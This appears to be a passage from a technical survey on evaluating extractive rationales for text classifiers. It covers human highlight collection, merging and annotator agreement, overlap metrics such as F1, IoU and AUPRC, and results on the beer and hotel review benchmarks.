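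The two procedures use the rationale differently, which may explain the conflict. Sufficiency is measured by giving a fragment to a model trained only on full texts, so a low score may reflect the unfamiliar format. The new classifier is trained on fragments and can learn to interpret them, but it can also learn patterns in how the attribution method selects words. Its success shows that the fragments contain enough information to recover the prediction, but not that the original model relied on those words.

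### Explanations written in free text

Word overlap does not work as a measure when a model explains its prediction in its own words, because a good explanation may contain none of the words a person would highlight. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) therefore evaluated explanations with human ratings and automatic scores. It fine-tuned two language models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to produce both a label and an explanation. The training data came from either e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, or the fact-checking dataset e-FEVER. It then tested the models on 19 out-of-distribution datasets covering inference, fact-checking and the detection of false statements in summaries.

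For each of 1,560 explanations from three of these datasets, three people judged whether the explanation justified the label. Of the automatic scores, Acceptability agreed best with their ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.48. This makes it useful for comparing models that differ greatly, but the correlation is too weak to settle small differences or judge a single explanation. The human study included only correctly predicted examples, so it provides little evidence about explanations for mistakes.

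Models that predicted labels better usually gave better explanations too, but there were large exceptions. On SICK, an inference dataset, T5 trained on e-FEVER had a macro F1 of 78.8 and an Acceptability score of 18.5 out of 100, while T5 trained on e-SNLI had 58.5 and 53.0. The e-SNLI model's higher Acceptability score may be partly artificial, because the scorer was trained partly on SNLI data.

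Writing explanations doesn't reliably protect a model from spurious correlations either. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) found that training models to explain themselves could improve robustness with little training data, but tended to reduce it with more. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to give one-word explanations and found that faithfulness generally improved across classification tasks and styles of explanation. The target words came from an attribution method, so its mistakes could have carried over into the explanations.

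## Collecting human highlights and scoring overlap with them

The overlap test needs people to mark the words that justify each label, while the shift tests need only texts and labels. *HateXplain* (2020), a collection of social media posts with such marks, traces the practice to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, who in 2007 used highlighted film reviews to train a better sentiment classifier. Highlights made for training don't always suit evaluation, so anyone who reuses an existing set should find out how its annotators worked.

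### What annotators mark

Some annotators are told to highlight enough evidence to justify the label, and others to highlight all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues call the first kind of highlight sufficient and the second comprehensive. Comprehensive highlights are much longer. In ERASER's validation set of film reviews, the original annotators had marked about 7% of the words. When DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in another 50 reviews, those people marked 19%.

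Precision can be misleading when the highlights are only sufficient. Suppose 40 words of a review express the reviewer's opinion, and the annotator stopped after marking 20 of them. A model that selects ten of the 40 at random has made no mistake, but on average only five will fall inside the highlight, so its expected precision is 50%.

For this reason, DeYoung and colleagues collected comprehensive highlights for parts of three of ERASER's seven datasets. Annotators took about five minutes per film review, at $8.50 an hour. Medical professionals took 31 minutes per clinical trial article, at about $13 an article. Crowd workers got $1.50 for a Wikipedia article that took them 21 minutes on average, or about $4.30 an hour, a rate DeYoung and colleagues say they didn't intend. At the film-review pace, two annotators would each need about 170 hours to highlight 2,000 reviews, so most evaluators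 will want to reuse existing highlights or annotate only a few hundred texts.

Annotators can mark words, phrases or whole sentences. ERASER has word-level highlights for e-SNLI, phrases for film reviews, and sentences for the fact-checking and reading comprehension datasets FEVER and MultiRC. The annotated beer reviews that Chang and colleagues use have aspect labels on whole sentences. Such a label shows where the reviewer discusses smell, but not which words carry the judgement. In the gueuze review, the smell sentence begins with "smell" and then "lots of". A generator that selected only those three words would have perfect precision, although they don't show whether the reviewer liked the smell. If a sentence covers both smell and palate, a smell model can select the palate half without penalty.

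Most collections give annotators the correct label and ask them to justify it. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) lets annotators choose the label themselves, because people often explain other people's choices badly. Showing the label ensures that all the highlights support the same answer, but it can push annotators to find evidence for a label they wouldn't have chosen. If annotators choose the label, the evaluator has to decide how to handle highlights that support different labels.

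Some labels depend on the absence of evidence. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech dataset, marks every word of a non-hateful post as 0, and HateXplain posts labelled "normal" have no highlights either. In e-SNLI, each text is a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had to mark words in both sentences for a contradiction, but could mark words only in the second for a "neutral" pair. A model that selected words from the first sentence of a neutral pair would therefore lose precision, even if its choice was sensible.

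### Merging several annotators

HateXplain has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, each with three annotators who chose between "normal", "offensive" and "hate speech". *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how much the rule for merging annotators' highlights matters. In a post insulting people who support immigration, all three annotators marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists", two marked "illegal" and "liberal", and one marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot".

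| Words kept in the merged highlight | Length | Precision of a model that selects all nine words |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by anyone | 9 | 1.00 |
| Marked by at least half | 6 | 0.67 |
| Marked by everyone | 4 | 0.44 |

The usual rule keeps words marked by at least half of the annotators. Here it drops "idiot", the plainest insult in the post, because only one of the three annotators marked it. That annotator had labelled the post offensive, while the other two had labelled it hate speech, so the highlights weren't all reasons for the same label. An evaluator can avoid mixing reasons for different labels by merging only the highlights of people who chose the final label, though that leaves fewer highlights per text.

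With two annotators, "at least half" keeps every word that either person marked, while "more than half" keeps only words that both marked. This affects HateXplain too, because *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) counts only annotators who supplied a highlight. If one of the three considered a post normal, a word needs just one of the remaining two votes. Posts that divided the annotators therefore tend to get more inclusive highlights than posts on which they agreed.

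Another option is to grade each word by the share of annotators who marked it, giving "immigration" a weight of 1 and "idiot" a weight of one third. Muscato and colleagues trained hate speech classifiers on highlights merged in several ways and conclude that graded highlights generally gave better results, though their figures are more mixed. One method, which trains the model's attention to match the highlights, reached a word-level F1 of 0.68 on HateXplain with graded highlights and 0.65 with majority highlights. On a Portuguese dataset, HateBRXplain, majority highlights did better, at 0.75 compared with 0.66. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so the 0.03 difference on HateXplain may not mean much.

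### How much annotators disagree

Muscato and colleagues report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For HateXplain, alpha is 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights. These figures seem too low to support Eilertsen and colleagues' description of the dataset's annotator reliability as strong. HateBRXplain, where two experts annotated comments about Brazilian politicians, has an alpha of 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights.

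Overlap between annotators is easier to compare with a model's score. Of the words that at least one of two annotators marked, both marked an average of 35% in HateXplain and 67% in HateBRXplain. These averages correspond to F1 scores of at most about 0.52 and 0.80. (The paper labels both percentages HateBRXplain, but the lower one evidently belongs to HateXplain.)

A model can beat the first figure without understanding hate speech better than people do. Eilertsen and colleagues' model, which was trained on highlights, has an F1 of 0.65 on HateXplain, but it is scored against merged highlights, which leave out some of the annotators' individual quirks. A fairer comparison would score each annotator against the merged highlights of the others.

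Some of ERASER's agreement figures are based on a more generous comparison. For film reviews, Wikipedia articles and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compare individual annotators with a majority highlight that includes their own votes. The average F1 for film reviews is 0.80, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.99. The high recall suggests that, with two annotators, the majority highlight contained only words both had marked, so each annotator's highlight would include all of them. In that case, the F1 between the two annotators would be at most 0.69. For FEVER, the researchers marked some texts themselves and compared the results with the existing highlights. This gave the highest F1, 0.87, but on only 24 documents.

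X-MuTeST raised agreement between annotators by holding extra guidance sessions and having them mark the data again. This kind of training is useful if the first round exposed unclear instructions. However, annotators can also learn a convention that other readers wouldn't share, so it is worth reporting agreement before and after the training.

To study disagreement between groups of people, Jakobsen and colleagues recruited annotators from two age groups and three ethnic groups (Black, Latino and white). One person from each of the six combinations annotated every text. Their analysis covers 744 annotators, each of whom annotated about ten texts. All six people chose the same label for only 209 of 480 customer reviews, 152 of 263 film-review sentences and 161 of 500 common-sense questions.

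On these texts, highlights still differed between groups. Young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar to other groups' on the two sentiment datasets, and white annotators' highlights were more similar to the others on average. The researchers then compared the highlights with post-hoc attributions from 16 models. The average F1 was 0.29. For a typical model, F1 was 0.054 higher with the best-matched group than with the worst-matched, so changing the annotators could change a score by almost a fifth.

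The groups contained 26 to 50 people per dataset, so a few unusual annotators could account for part of a small difference. Jakobsen and colleagues also excluded many people whose reported ethnicity didn't match their recruitment profile, especially Latino annotators who identified as white. For both reasons, a difference between any single pair of groups is weak evidence. Reporting who the annotators were still makes sense, particularly for subjective labels.

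### Whether a highlight is enough to predict the label

If human highlights contain the reason for the label, a model should be able to predict the label from them. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this on six datasets in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, and found that the highlights often had poor sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores.

Some highlights scored poorly because the annotator had marked too little. To check the claim that the album "No Way Out" appeared in 1997, a model needs both the album's title and its release date. The annotator left out the title, and the highlight's sufficiency was only 0.005 on a scale where 1 is best. In a comment containing two personal attacks, an annotator marked only one. That highlight's sufficiency was 1.0, but removing it hardly changed the prediction because the other attack remained.

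In other cases the model was at fault. One e-SNLI pair describes a man who sits on a couch in the first sentence and is lying down in the second. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the highlight's sufficiency was 0.002. Human highlights also had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest on five of the six datasets, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate model.

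Carton and colleagues then measured RoBERTa's accuracy under three conditions: trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts but tested on highlights alone, and trained and tested on highlights alone. The last condition lets the model adapt to fragments. On four of the six datasets, at least one highlight condition gave higher accuracy than full text. By this standard, human highlights were good for FEVER, MultiRC and film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks.

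We can learn little from the SST result about how well people can mark reasons, because nobody marked the highlights directly. Carton and colleagues derived them from sentiment ratings of phrases, using an algorithm that kept phrases with stronger sentiment than any of their parts.

Training on highlights can also make them seem more informative than they are. RoBERTa's accuracy on e-SNLI highlights improved significantly after such training. But annotators of neutral pairs were allowed to mark words only in the second sentence, so a model could learn to predict "neutral" whenever the first sentence has no marked words. The annotation rules thus create a code similar to those that generators can create through their selections. Some of the improvement may come from this code rather than from the content of the highlighted words.

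It also matters how much the highlighted words depend on each other. Carton and colleagues removed random words from the highlights and measured how quickly the scores fell. Film reviews, SST and the Wikipedia comments had many redundant words, so part of a highlight was often enough. Highlights in e-SNLI and MultiRC depended more on several words or sentences together. Low recall is therefore less worrying for a film review than for a reading comprehension question, where the missing part may be essential.

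### Precision, recall, F1 and intersection over union

Let $R$ be the set of word positions in the rationale, $H$ the set in the human highlight, and $|\cdot|$ the number of positions in a set. The usual measures for a single text are

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{|R\cap H|}{|R|}\qquad \text{Recall}=\frac{|R\cap H|}{|H|}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|R\cap H|}{|R|+|H|}\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|R\cap H|}{|R\cup H|}$$

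IoU stands for intersection over union, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either.

Suppose a beer review has 100 words and the smell highlight covers 20 of them. The model selects 10 words, 6 of them inside the highlight. Precision is 6/10 = 0.6 and recall is 6/20 = 0.3. F1 is (2 × 6)/(10 + 20) = 0.4. Together, the two sets contain 10 + 20 − 6 = 24 different words, so IoU is 6/24 = 0.25.

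To interpret these numbers, the evaluator needs to know what random and perfect selection would score at the same length. Ten random words would include two highlighted ones on average. Ten perfectly chosen words would all be inside the highlight but would cover only half of it.

| Measure | Random selection | The model | Best possible with ten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
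| Recall | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For a text of $N$ words, with $k$ words selected and $h$ highlighted, the expected F1 of random selection and the highest possible F1 are

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{2kh}{N(k+h)}\qquad F_{\max}=\frac{2\min(k,h)}{k+h}$$

Suppose a model selects 10 words from a 100-word review, and 6 of them fall within a 20-word human highlight. Its precision is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.4. That F1 is better than it looks, because it lies halfway between 0.13, the expected score for 10 words chosen at random, and 0.67, the highest score possible with 10 words. If the model selected 20 words and 12 were highlighted, precision would still be 0.6, but F1 would rise to 0.6 because the rationale would be as long as the highlight. Evaluators should therefore compare models at the same rationale length, preferably close to the average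 highlight length. In the beer data, highlights average about 23 words for appearance, 18 for smell and 13 for palate, so no single length suits all three aspects.

Random selection can be too weak a baseline if the evidence tends to appear in the same place in each text. Beer reviewers often describe appearance first, so a rule that always selects the opening words might score well on that aspect even though it ignores their content. This rule is easy to add as a second baseline.

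Precision is the most useful measure when the rationale is deliberately much shorter than the highlight, such as a few words from a highlighted sentence. Recall is informative only if the highlights are comprehensive and the model can select enough words to cover them. F1 is a reasonable summary when the rationale and highlight are similar in length. For a single text, IoU gives no information beyond F1, because IoU = F1/(2 − F1), but it is useful for deciding whether two spans match.

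### Matching spans

DeYoung and colleagues use IoU to compare spans, which are unbroken runs of words. A selected span matches if its IoU with any highlighted span is more than 0.5. They calculate an F1 score, usually called IoU F1, from the share of selected spans and the share of highlighted spans that match. The score suits models that select phrases or sentences because it tolerates small differences at the edges of a span.

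Researchers use the same name for different calculations. Jakobsen and colleagues compare the entire rationale with the entire highlight and give the text a score of 1 if the IoU is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) find the best IoU for each selected span and each highlighted span without applying a threshold, average the two groups separately, and combine the averages into an F1 score.

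Suppose the highlight in the 100-word review has two spans, one of 13 words and one of seven. The model selects six consecutive words from the seven-word span and four consecutive unhighlighted words elsewhere. The six-word selection has an IoU of 6/7 = 0.86 with the seven-word span, and the four-word selection has an IoU of 0. Half of the model's spans and half of the highlighted spans match, so the score is 0.50 under DeYoung and colleagues' definition. The score is 0 under Jakobsen and colleagues' definition, because the overall IoU is only 0.25, and 0.43 under Brinner and Zarrieß's definition.

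The wording of the threshold can change the IoU F1 score. If the highlight is a single span of 20 words and the model selects 10 consecutive words inside it, the IoU is exactly 0.5, which counts as a match if the threshold is "at least 0.5" but not if it is "more than 0.5". The evaluator should state the formula and avoid comparing IoU F1 scores from papers that define them differently.

Span matching also gives low scores to models that select scattered words. DeYoung and colleagues tested their version of Lei and colleagues' design on film reviews, where it had a word-level F1 of 0.32 but an IoU F1 of only 0.01. Training the same design on human highlights raised its IoU F1 to 0.12 and lowered its word-level F1 to 0.29. Because the two measures rank these versions differently, it is best to report both, along with the average number and length of the selected spans.

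### Scoring a ranking of words

For post-hoc attribution scores, evaluators can use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well the scores rank highlighted words above the others. The evaluator calculates precision and recall for the words above a threshold as it is lowered, then summarizes the resulting curve as a single number, commonly by averaging the precision at each highlighted word. If a text has two highlighted words, ranked first and third, precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83.

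AUPRC avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but it doesn't suit a select-then-predict model very well, because the ranking of the unselected words doesn't affect the predictor's input.

The chance level again varies between datasets. For long texts it is close to the share of highlighted words, but evaluators should measure it with random scores rather than assume this. DeYoung and colleagues found a chance level of 0.01 for clinical trial articles, 0.26 for film reviews and 0.59 for common-sense questions. On film reviews, attention scored 0.42, clearly above chance. Its score on common-sense questions was higher, at 0.61, but barely above chance, and LIME's score of 0.54 was below chance.

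F1 at the annotated length is easier to interpret. For each text, the evaluator selects as many of the highest-scoring words as the annotator highlighted. The rationale and highlight then have the same length, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. If the annotator highlighted 20 words in the 100-word review and 11 of them are among the 20 highest-scoring words, all three are 0.55. The maximum is 1, and the chance level is the share of words highlighted, here 0.2.

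However, this measure sets the length for each text using the highlight, which a deployed model wouldn't have. Jakobsen and colleagues use a milder version, in which the length of each rationale depends on the average share of words that a group of annotators marked in the dataset. Neither version works for a model that has already selected a fixed number of words, unless the evaluator can change that number without retraining.

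Brinner and Zarrieß report results at the annotated length. On film reviews, scoring words at random gave an F1 of 0.31, and a model trained on human highlights gave 0.63. Lei and colleagues' design scored 0.51. Brinner and Zarrieß's model, which classifies the full text and scores its words at the same time, scored 0.54 without training on highlights, about 70% of the way from the random result to that of the model trained on highlights.

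The model trained on highlights isn't a strict upper limit. It scored 0.17 on Brinner and Zarrieß's span measure at the same length, while their own model scored 0.20. They attribute this to the highlights in the training data being shorter than the comprehensive ones in the test set.

They also report a word-level F1 averaged over 19 rationale lengths, from 5% to 95% of the text. Even a perfect ranking would score well below 1 on this measure, because most of those lengths are far from the length of the highlight. If people marked 30% of the words, a perfect ranking would average only about 0.67, so their model's score of 0.47 is better than it looks.

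### Averaging, tokenization and tuning

Papers don't always explain how they average scores over texts. Eilertsen and colleagues report a precision of 0.937 and a recall of 0.579 on HateXplain, which would give an F1 of 0.72. They report an F1 of 0.65, probably because they calculated F1 for each post and then averaged. Averaging per text can give an F1 below both average precision and average recall, as in DeYoung and colleagues' agreement figures for Wikipedia articles (0.62, compared with 0.65 and 0.73). Pooling all the words before calculating F1 is also defensible, but it gives more weight to long texts, so the results aren't comparable with per-text averages.

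Texts without highlights need a separate scoring rule. Suppose 400 of 1,000 HateXplain posts are normal, and so have no highlights, and the model's average F1 on the other 600 is 0.50. If the model selects some words in every post and the evaluator scores the normal ones 0, the average over all posts falls to 0.30. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) avoids a similar problem by leaving neutral tweets, which have no highlights, out of its main dataset. For HateXplain, the clearest approach is to calculate overlap only for posts with highlights and to report separately how many words the model selects in normal posts.

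The rationale and highlight must also use the same units. Models such as BERT break unusual words into pieces. Suppose a person highlights "barnyaardy funk", and the model splits "barnyaardy" into four pieces but keeps "funk" whole. If the model selects only "barnyaardy", its recall is 0.8 when counted in pieces but 0.5 when counted in words. Eilertsen and colleagues use character positions to match highlighted text to the model's pieces. It is better to compute the final score in words, with a stated rule for words that the model selected only in part.

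Long texts cause another mismatch. Film reviews in ERASER average 774 words, but BERT can process at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. If the evaluator cuts off the end of a review, the model can't select any highlighted words there. A score for the whole system should still count those words as missed. Excluding them limits the score to the text the model received.

Evaluators should never use the annotated test set to choose the model's settings, its rationale length or when to stop training. If someone tries 20 equally good settings whose overlap scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best will look almost four points better than average. Chang and colleagues avoid this by using validation accuracy to choose models before scoring them on the annotated reviews. Anyone who wants to tune on highlights should set some aside for that purpose and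 say so, because the method then depends on human highlights.

Small annotated sets also make average F1 less certain. If F1 varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 994 reviews has a 95% margin of error of about 0.02. With 50 reviews, the margin is 0.08, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

### Asking people to guess from the rationale

An evaluator without human highlights can show people only the rationale and ask them to guess the topic or the label. Chang and colleagues had crowd workers guess which of three aspects of the beer a rationale described. The score is the share of correct guesses, and random guessing would score one third on average.

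The choice of question determines which mistakes the test can find. If a smell model selects the palate sentence, people asked for the topic will probably answer "palate", which exposes the error. People asked for the label may well guess correctly, since smell and palate scores tend to agree. If an appearance model selects "yellow", people can identify the topic but not the label, so only the label question exposes the error. Asking both questions catches both mistakes. A rationale consisting of a full stop should fail on either question, since people don't know the code that the generator and predictor share.

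For comparison, people should also guess from the same number of random words and, for texts that have them, from human highlights. The same person shouldn't see two rationales from one review, because the first could give away the answer to the second. Rationales should be the same length for every model, since longer ones are easier to guess from. With 400 independent guesses and an accuracy of around 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points.

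Guessing gives credit for useful words that an annotator didn't mark, and it avoids the problems of merging highlights and matching spans. But it needs new participants for every model, while one set of highlights can be reused for years. A rationale can also score well just by including an obvious word like "aroma", which is enough to identify the topic, even if it leaves out everything the reviewer said about the aroma.

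## A combined evaluation on beer and hotel reviews

In their second experiment, on beer reviews, Chang and colleagues measured the same trained models' accuracy on reviews whose aspect scores are weakly correlated, and their overlap with human highlights on the reviews that have them. The models had similar accuracies but very different overlap scores. Later papers use the same beer reviews and a collection of hotel reviews as standard benchmarks, but often in ways that make the scores impossible to compare.

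### The beer experiment

Chang and colleagues first fitted a linear regression to predict the target aspect's score from the other aspects' scores, excluding the overall score. They drew the first training environment from the quarter of reviews with the smallest prediction errors and the second from the next quarter. Each environment had 5,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. They drew 2,000 validation reviews from the half with the largest errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, they counted scores of 0.4 or less as negative and scores above 0.6 as positive.

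A smell model is therefore trained on reviews in which the palate sentence predicts the smell score well, then tested on reviews in which it should predict the score less well. The experiment compares three methods. RNP is the original design of Lei and colleagues, trained with the MMI criterion. 3PLAYER, from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, trains the generator to leave no predictive text unselected. INVRAT is the three-network invariance method. All three use recurrent networks and select 10, 20 or 30 consecutive words.

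For each aspect and length, the researchers kept the version with the best validation accuracy and compared its rationales with the human highlights. Each cell below gives validation accuracy, then F1 overlap.

| Aspect and length | RNP | 3PLAYER | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10 words | 75.20 / 8.07 | 77.55 / 9.50 | 75.65 / 29.43 |
| Appearance, 20 words | 77.70 / 12.31 | 82.56 / 14.47 | 81.30 / 53.48 |
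| Appearance, 30 words | 81.65 / 29.29 | 80.55 / 14.03 | 82.85 / 60.70 |
| Smell, 10 words | 75.30 / 20.30 | 80.75 / 32.57 | 77.95 / 32.36 |
| Smell, 20 words | 78.85 / 34.25 | 82.95 / 35.81 | 81.90 / 42.62 |
| Smell, 30 words | 83.10 / 48.02 | 84.40 / 39.67 | 84.40 / 53.75 |
| Palate, 10 words | 75.00 / 21.40 | 76.60 / 10.65 | 76.10 / 24.86 |
| Palate, 20 words | 77.10 / 21.60 | 79.75 / 22.63 | 80.45 / 48.00 |
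| Palate, 30 words | 78.55 / 24.47 | 81.85 / 28.18 | 81.00 / 33.87 |

With 20-word rationales for appearance, the three methods differ by less than five points in accuracy, but INVRAT's F1 is about four times as high as the others'. On average, 12 of INVRAT's 20 words were inside the human highlight, compared with three for each of the other methods. People highlighted about 18.5% of the words in these reviews, so 20 words chosen at random would include nearly four highlighted words. RNP and 3PLAYER therefore did no better than chance at finding the appearance sentence.

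Anyone choosing by accuracy would usually have picked 3PLAYER, which had the highest accuracy in six of the nine rows and tied with INVRAT in another. In five of those six rows, INVRAT's rationales overlapped more with the human highlights. Averaged over all nine rows, 3PLAYER had slightly higher accuracy than INVRAT (80.8% versus 80.2%) but a much lower F1 score (23.1 versus 42.1).

The exception is smell at 10 words, where 3PLAYER beat INVRAT by almost three points of accuracy and very slightly on overlap. The table has only one result per cell and doesn't show how much results varied between training runs. A 39-point gap is too large to result from the sample of annotated reviews, but a different random seed could change it considerably.

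### Why accuracy barely separated the methods

Part of the explanation is that 2,000 reviews can't distinguish models this similar. At an accuracy of around 80%, a difference of about 2.5 points could easily come from the choice of reviews, so 3PLAYER's lead of 1.26 points over INVRAT on appearance means little. (With 2,000 reviews, accuracy can only be a multiple of 0.05%, so the 82.56 is probably a slip for 82.55.)

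An experiment by Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, suggests another part. They took the highlighted words from smell reviews, replaced some of them with random words from elsewhere in the same review, and gave the result to a trained RNP predictor. Once about 60% of the highlighted words were in place, restoring the rest improved accuracy only slowly. A rationale can therefore miss much of the highlight and still give nearly the same accuracy as a complete one.

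This can't fully explain the results for RNP and 3PLAYER, because only about 15% of the words they selected for appearance were in the human highlight. If the other 17 words had been noise, accuracy should have been poor. Those words must have carried information about the label, either because they described correlated aspects of the beer or because the generator encoded the label in its selection. The published scores don't show which, so what follows is inference.

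If the models relied on other aspects, the validation reviews may not have penalized them much. Two aspects can have the same label even when the regression error is large. Suppose the regression predicts 0.7 for appearance from the other scores and the reviewer gives 1.0. The error of 0.3 is large, but both numbers are positive, so a model that reads the palate sentence will still predict the right label. The regression also ignores the overall score, so the procedure doesn't directly weaken the link between appearance and the reviewer's verdict, and a model that selects the verdict could do well on both halves of the data.

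The choice of model version also helps the weaker methods. Chang and colleagues picked each version by its accuracy on the shifted validation set and then reported that same accuracy. This makes the figure optimistic for every method and favours versions that happened to rely least on cues that fail under the shift. The table also omits accuracy on correlated reviews and the accuracy of a full-text model, so readers cannot work out how much accuracy each method lost under the shift.

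An evaluator could partly resolve this by counting how often each of the other aspects, and the overall score, has the same label as the target in the validation set, and reporting accuracy separately for reviews where the labels agree and where they disagree. If 3PLAYER relied on the palate sentence, its accuracy would collapse on reviews where the labels disagree, but not if it used a code based on the right sentence.

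### Recovering the highlight length from the scores

Precision and recall are enough to work out how long the highlights were, since both have the same number of matching words on top. For rationales of $k$ words, the average highlight length is

$$h=k\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

INVRAT's precision for appearance at 10 words is 49.54% and its recall is 20.93%, so the human highlights average 10 × 49.54/20.93 = 23.7 words. Ten perfectly chosen words would therefore have an F1 of 2 × 10/(10 + 23.7), or about 59%. INVRAT's F1 of 29.43 is about half that maximum. The maximum is about 92 at 20 words and 88 at 30, and INVRAT reached 58% of it at 20 words and 69% at 30.

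On palate, INVRAT's F1 fell from 48.00 at 20 words to 33.87 at 30, while its validation accuracy rose slightly. The highlights here are about 17 words long, so the highest possible F1 falls from 91 to 72, which explains some of the drop. But recall also fell, from 52.75% to 46.91%, with the average number of highlighted words in the rationale falling from about 8.8 to 8.0. Recall could not have fallen if the model had kept its 20-word chunk and added ten words, so in some reviews it must have moved to a different part of the text. A plausible reason is that a 30-word chunk also has room for the verdict or a neighbouring aspect, and the MMI part of the objective rewards including them.

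### The guessing test

In Chang and colleagues' guessing test, crowd workers name the aspect that a rationale describes. The researchers set aside 400 reviews for each of the three aspects, again from the half with weakly correlated scores, and ran every method at all three lengths. Workers guessed correctly most often with INVRAT's rationales in every case, according to a bar chart without exact figures.

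This supports the overlap results using reviews that the annotators never marked. But some rationales name the aspect outright. In one review of a coffee stout, INVRAT's smell rationale includes "as for aroma". The guesses therefore show that INVRAT tended to select the right part of the review, but not that it selected the words that explain the score.

### The versions of the two benchmarks

Most papers train on a smaller version of the beer data, which Lei and colleagues selected to remove most of the correlation between aspects, rather than on the correlated reviews that INVRAT was built for. This version has about 34,000 training reviews for appearance, 30,000 for smell and 27,000 for palate, with equal numbers of positive and negative labels. A wrong rationale here is less likely to come from a correlated aspect and more likely to come from poor training or a code between the generator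 and predictor.

The annotated beer reviews are much less balanced. According to the dataset statistics in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, 923 of the 936 labelled appearance reviews are positive, as are 848 of 877 for smell and 785 of 805 for palate. Overlap scores on beer therefore measure agreement almost entirely on positive reviews. If a generator selected the right words in every positive review but only a full stop in every negative one, its F1 would barely drop. Detecting this failure would require more negative reviews with highlights.

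The imbalance also affects how to interpret accuracy. A rule that always predicts "positive" would be right on 98.6% of the annotated appearance reviews and 76% of those in the usual validation set. An accuracy of 80% is far below that rule on the first set but slightly above it on the second, so researchers should state which set they used.

The hotel benchmark consists of TripAdvisor reviews with separate ratings for location, service and cleanliness. Ratings below three stars count as negative and those above three as positive. The training sets have about 14,000 reviews for location, 100,000 for service and 150,000 for cleanliness; the last two are larger than the beer training sets. Only 200 reviews per aspect have human highlights, split almost evenly between positive and negative. If the standard deviation of F1 across reviews is 0.3, an average over 200 reviews has a 95% margin of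 error of about four points.

Hotel labels are easy to predict, so accuracy is even less informative than it is for beer. For cleanliness, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.0% and an F1 of 31.6 for RNP. The best of their own models has a lower accuracy, 95.5%, but a higher F1, 39.4.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, found an easy way to expose some of these failures without highlights. They trained RNP on hotel reviews and then gave its predictor the full reviews. The predictor had done well on the generator's rationales, but it classified every full cleanliness review as negative and identified only 1% of the positive service reviews. Difficulty with input longer than the fragments it was trained on seems unlikely to be the main reason, since the predictor in their own method had not seen full reviews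 during joint training either, and it handled them well in most cases.

### Scores from 2025

Two papers from 2025 report F1 scores on the decorrelated beer data. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* adds the attack described earlier, called A2I, to RNP and to FR, a variant of RNP in which the generator and predictor share an encoder. *Breaking Free from MMI* replaces the generator's accuracy objective. Its method, N2R, trains the generator to select words whose representation in the predictor's encoder has a large norm (vector length). The idea is that a network responds strongly to input it has learned to use and weakly to noise.

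The table gives the F1 scores by encoder and rationale length. GRU is a type of recurrent network.

| Method | Encoder | Length | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | GRU | 10% | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| FR with A2I | GRU | 10% | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 |
| RNP | GRU | 15% | 66.5 | 65.8 | – |
| N2R | GRU | 15% | 72.7 | 68.7 | – |
| RNP | GRU | 20% | 72.1 | 49.8 | 58.8 |
| FR with A2I | GRU | 20% | 82.7 | 71.2 | 53.7 |
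| RNP | GRU | 30% | 65.7 | 52.0 | 41.5 |
| FR with A2I | GRU | 30% | 74.6 | 55.1 | 44.2 |
| FR with A2I | BERT | 10% | 33.6 | 40.5 | 33.3 |
| N2R | BERT | 10% | 49.9 | 57.6 | – |

Much of the variation comes from rationale length. For appearance, FR with A2I scores 82.7 at 20% and 74.6 at 30%, but its recall rises from 85.6% to 95.3%. The longer rationale covers nearly all of the highlight, so its remaining words must come from outside it. It reaches about 95% of the highest score possible at its length, compared with 86% for the shorter one.

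Other runs make the gains from A2I look less certain. Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for all their text experiments and found that A2I raised RNP's F1 in all nine beer settings, by up to 9.0 points. The 15% rows come from *Breaking Free from MMI*, which averages over five seeds and also tests A2I. There, A2I's gains over RNP were much smaller, at 0.6 points on appearance and 1.8 on smell.

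The hotel service results show one reason for such differences. With a single seed and 11% of words selected, A2I raised RNP's F1 from 33.5 to 47.1. However, the RNP figure came from an earlier paper, and when Liu and colleagues ran RNP themselves, with 15% of words selected, its F1 averaged 46.8. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from a weak baseline.

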